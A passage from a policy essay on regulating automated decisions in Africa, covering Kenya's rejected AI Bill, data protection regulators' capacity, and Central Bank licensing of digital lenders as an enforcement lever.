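There is some evidence that a data protection regulator can stop an AI system without an AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Senegal's regulator rejected an application to use facial recognition in a workplace and told the controller to record attendance by less intrusive means. This was a fairly easy case because the regulator could tell, without testing the software, that scanning faces was excessive. Bias in a credit model is harder to detect without testing, since a biased model looks the same from outside as a fair one.

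One objection to governing AI through data protection law is that AI can do harm without personal data. For example, a model that predicts crop disease from satellite images could direct aid to the wrong districts, and a data protection regulator would have no authority over it. This limit matters much less for loans, jobs and benefits, where the software nearly always uses information about the applicant.

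Overstretched regulators are a more serious problem. The Forum's Mercy King'Ori told TechCabal that "what has really been challenged is capacity among regulators". Most have yet to show that they can apply their existing automated-decision clauses. Chad's Senate has nonetheless adopted a bill that would also make the country's data protection regulator responsible for cybersecurity, drones, social networks and AI, according to Tech Hive Advisory.

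Defenders of using the existing regulator can answer that a new agency would have the same shortage of experts and would have to build its complaints system, register and inspection procedures from nothing. That is a good reason to start with the existing regulator, but only if its budget grows with its duties.

### Kenya's AI Bill

Kenya's Senate published the Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, on 19 February 2026. The bill would create an AI Commissioner. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) says the Commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. High-risk systems would include those in finance, employment, healthcare and public administration.

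Organisations would have to assess a high-risk system's dangers and effects on human rights before using it. They would also have to keep records and be able to explain the system's decisions. People affected by automated decisions would have a right to human intervention. The Commissioner could inspect systems, summon witnesses and impose fines, and would keep a public register of high-risk systems.

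The Bill's maximum penalty for using a high-risk system without an assessment is 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both. The data protection regulator can already impose fines that large, but the prison term could change how directors behave, because a director who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence would be personally guilty. The maximum penalty for breaching the Bill's transparency duties is only 1 million shillings, six months in prison, or both, even though these duties matter most to someone who does not know that software refused her.

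Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act and regulation 22 already provide for a right to reasons and human review when machines make decisions. Supporters of the Bill sometimes overlook this. Techweez (2026) wrote that the Act "has nothing to say" about such decisions and that the Bill would fill the gap with these same rights. A second right to human review would add little unless somebody enforced it.

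Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing paper from the University of Nairobi, finds other gaps:

- The duty to explain high-risk systems depends on how later regulations define "high risk". A loan app could end up outside the category, although the Bill names finance as a high-risk sector.
- A person harmed by a system would get no right to sue for damages under the Bill, so she would depend on the Commissioner to act.
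- A Kenyan bank that built its scoring system on a foreign AI model would have duties, but the model's developer would have none. South Korea's AI law, by contrast, puts duties on foreign operators whose services Koreans use.

### Would a new agency add capacity or divide it?

Critics of the Bill complain about the number of new institutions. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner*, counts three, but the Senate's digest describes only two, the Commissioner's office and an advisory committee that the Commissioner would chair. The committee would not be much of a burden, since it would have to meet only four times a year.

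The overlap with existing regulators is a stronger objection. The law firm Oraro asks for a clear division of roles between the new office and the Data Protection Commissioner. Latif also points to overlap with the Central Bank and the insurance and capital markets regulators, none of which would have a seat on the advisory committee. A borrower who is refused a loan could complain to three authorities, and each could refer her to another.

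The Bill would let the Commissioner delegate powers to any regulator created by an Act of Parliament. The Central Bank could then check lenders' software while the Commissioner concentrated on hospitals or government agencies. Latif calls this theoretical because the Bill has no procedure for sharing cases or settling disputes over who handles them.

The case for a new office probably depends on money. The office would be funded by allocations from the National Assembly, donations and its own earnings, which Latif considers "entirely inadequate" for its duties. If Kenya can afford ten people who know how to test a credit model, splitting them between two agencies adds no testers but means paying for two sets of managers and two complaints desks. A new agency adds capacity only if it brings money and people that the existing regulator could not have had.

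Latif also praises the new office's independence, but some details in the digest cast doubt on it. The Commissioner would serve five years and could be reappointed once, so pleasing the government might help secure reappointment. The president could also remove the Commissioner for incompetence on a minister's recommendation. Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner serves a single term, which better suits an official who may have to investigate a state benefits system.

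None of this will be tested soon, because the Senate's ICT committee rejected the Bill in October. The committee thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Ngugi thinks the concern is reasonable, since many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins. The committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill and wait for a national policy before legislating (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). allAfrica reported that the government opened a public consultation on a draft of that policy in July.

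### Rwanda and South Africa

Rwanda's government has approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. Tech Hive Advisory describes it both as a body to help carry out the country's AI plans and as one of several new AI regulators, along with authorities in Mozambique and Tanzania. These two roles can conflict. If ministers judge an agency by how many public services adopt AI, its staff will be reluctant to suspend one of those services. The Rwandan agency is too new to have an enforcement record.

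South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in spring 2026, but the government withdrew it after people found that it cited sources an AI system had invented. An independent panel of experts is now redrafting it.

Before the Cabinet approved the draft policy, nobody checked whether the articles it cited existed, which is far easier than checking whether a lender's model is fair. The fake references do not prove that the policy's proposals were bad. The delay leaves section 71 of South Africa's data protection act as the country's main rule on automated decisions. The Information Regulator is seeking amendments to the act and preparing guidance on impact assessments, so the act may change before a new law appears.

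### Licensing digital lenders

In Kenya and Nigeria, the authority that approves digital lenders is separate from the data protection regulator. In Kenya, the Central Bank licenses digital lenders. The data protection regulator registers them as data controllers, which does not give them permission to lend. In Nigeria, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission approves loan apps, while the Nigeria Data Protection Commission supervises how they use personal data.

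Kenya's Parliament put digital lenders under the Central Bank after widespread consumer complaints, and licensing began in March 2022. The bank had licensed 281 lenders by 1 October 2026, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). *CBK Urges Kenyans to Report Illegal Loan Apps* (Kamau, 2026) gave the July total as 256, but allAfrica reported 252, which is consistent with the October total after the 29 new licences.

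The bank had received more than 800 applications by July, so at most about a third have led to a licence, though many of the others are still under review.

Kipkemoi (2026), in *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders*, reports that licensed digital lenders had made 8.37 million loans worth 150.56 billion shillings by May 2026, an average of about 18,000 shillings ($138) per loan.

Before granting a licence, the Central Bank reviews the lender's business model, its consumer protection and whether its owners and managers are fit to run it, but does not have to test its software. Latif notes that the bank's 2022 regulations recognise lending by algorithm but do not regulate the decision-making logic. A lender can therefore get a licence without anyone examining how it decides whom to refuse.

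In August 2025 the Central Bank issued guidelines requiring lenders to comply with the Data Protection Act and obtain a clearance certificate from the data protection regulator, according to Business Daily's *Spam messaging, doxing*. Senegal's data protection regulator signed a partnership agreement with the country's observatory of financial services in 2026, which could lead to a similar arrangement.

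### Why a licence may work where a fine does not

The market trader's lender would save about 7.8 million shillings a year by not reviewing refusals, which is more than Kenya's largest fine. Suppose the lender makes 60 million shillings a year in profit and would lose all of it if the Central Bank withdrew its licence for a year. Complying is then cheaper if the yearly chance of losing the licence is above 13%, because 13% of 60 million is 7.8 million.

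Licensing also shifts the burden of delay from the regulator to the company. After imposing a fine, a regulator may spend years in court trying to collect it while the lender keeps operating. Under licensing, an applicant cannot lawfully lend until the Central Bank is satisfied, so delay costs the company money.

Authorities could also ask app stores to remove a lender's loan app. The lender would lose most of its new customers at once, and nobody would have to collect a fine. But the store would have to cooperate, people who already have the app could keep using it, and the lender might return under another name.

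So far, there is stronger evidence that licensing gives lenders a reason to comply than that it has improved compliance. In 2024, two years after licensing began, digital financial companies still accounted for a third of the Kenyan data protection regulator's determinations, Business Daily found. The regulator fined one lender, Ceres Tech, 2.6 million shillings over unsolicited messages and calls, and the High Court upheld the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum also mentions repeat offenders. However, these figures are not a proper test of the threat of losing a licence, because many lenders were unlicensed in 2024 and the clearance certificates came later.

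An unlicensed lender is much easier to detect than an automated refusal, because anyone can compare an app's name with the Central Bank's list. This partly answers the common objection that the worst lenders will not apply for a licence. Kamau reports that the Central Bank has asked Kenyans to report unlicensed apps, which suggests that some still operate.

Lenders may also not believe a threat to close them, because a central bank is unlikely to shut down a lender with thousands of customers over a missing notice. A temporary ban on new loans would be easier to use and would still cost the lender more than most fines.

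The clearance certificate could be the most useful part, depending on what the data protection regulator checks before issuing one. At its recent rate of inspections, the regulator would need about six years to visit all 281 lenders. It could instead ask each lender for the text of its refusal notice and the number of refusals it reconsidered last year. If a lender had no notice, the regulator could withhold the certificate without examining any software.

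Draft 2026 regulations from Nigeria's consumer regulator would restrict profiling and automated decisions that exploit vulnerable consumers, Tech Hive Advisory reports. Pre-ticked boxes and bundled consent would not count as consent. The trader had to accept automated scoring to open the app, so under these rules she could argue that her consent was bundled. That would give her a better case than she has under Nigeria's data protection law. Tech Hive Advisory does not say how many loan apps have been approved or delisted, so its account does not show how often Nigerian lenders lose their approval.

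Licensing suits industries where companies need permission to operate and can lose it, but it can't cover every important system. Employers do not need a licence to sort job applications, and Kenya's government does not license its own Social Health Authority.

### Do rights matter if nobody enforces them?

Some people argue that legal rights influence companies, especially multinationals, even when enforcement is weak. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes how this can happen with European law. If a bank in the EU buys credit scores from a company in Nairobi, it may demand evidence of testing, data quality and human oversight as a condition of the contract. The company must then provide that evidence even if no Kenyan official asks for it.

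This support is weaker than it seems. Okoro and Radeljić worked from legal texts, documents and hypothetical business scenarios, and did not measure what companies do. The pressure also comes from a law that European regulators enforce, and it is strongest for systems that serve European clients. It may never affect a Kenyan app that lends only to Kenyans.

Davis and Hunter's South African test is better evidence about local rights because half of the companies gave a substantive answer before the regulator had fined anyone.

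Courts can also apply a right that regulators have neglected. Kenyans have begun to bring cases about AI. In spring 2026, Tech Hive Advisory reported a petition against Safaricom over its large-scale use of AI systems. iAfrica reported that the High Court issued an order on 6 February in another case, in which the petitioners argued that a lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. Both petitions invoke constitutional rights, and neither is known to rely on section 35, the automated-decision clause.

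The argument against unenforced rights is that they give false assurance. A government can point to its clause on automated decisions and put off harder measures, such as paying for inspections. Juma and Faturoti cite research warning that weak enforcement and a lack of real remedies can undo the benefits of a comprehensive law.

These laws may mislead foreign governments more easily than the public. Tech Hive Advisory reports that Colombia has proposed recognising Kenya and South Africa as countries that protect personal data adequately, and that Kenya's talks with the EU on a similar decision are in their final stages. A Colombian official who read section 35 of Kenya's law or section 71 of South Africa's would find a respectable protection, but couldn't tell from the text that there is no known case of a regulator applying it. The EU talks could help if European negotiators asked Kenya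 for examples of section 35 being applied.

Ordinary Kenyans are less likely to feel falsely assured by the right in section 35, because most borrowers probably don't know it exists. Even a technology news site overlooked it.

Neither argument justifies repealing a clause, since keeping it does little harm and a future judge could apply it. Publishing the number of complaints and orders under each section of the law would also reduce the false assurance, because zeros for section 35 would show that it isn't being enforced.

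### Who has to act first

The options look different when sorted by who has to take the first step.

| Option | First step | If nobody takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to an explanation or human review (Angola's draft, Ghana's Bill, Kenya's section 35) | The individual asks | The refusal stands |
| Notice of refusal (Kenya's section 35, Angola's draft for credit reports) | The company tells the applicant | She may never learn why she was refused |
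| Assessment before use (Kenya's AI Bill) | The company writes it | Outsiders are unlikely to notice |
| Licence (Kenya's Central Bank) | The company applies | Its name is missing from a public list |
| Inspection | The state chooses whom to visit | The system carries on unseen |

Rights that individuals must invoke themselves cost the state the least, but they have the poorest record. They place the heaviest burden on the person affected, who has the least information about the decision.

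Duties on companies work better when outsiders can see a breach. Anyone can spot that a lender has no licence, but probably only an inspector would discover that it skipped an assessment. This is a reason to make the less visible duties conditions of the licence. If Kenya's Central Bank required every licensed lender to send refusal notices, lenders would have to tell applicants, without being asked, that they could request a new decision. A lender that failed to do so could lose its licence.

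Inspections can find refusals that nobody has complained about, but they cost the most, so a small regulator has to save them for the systems that affect the most people. Public agencies are good candidates because they have no licence that a regulator could threaten to revoke. With a public register of these agencies' systems, which Kenya's AI Bill would have required for high-risk ones, inspectors and journalists would at least know where to look.
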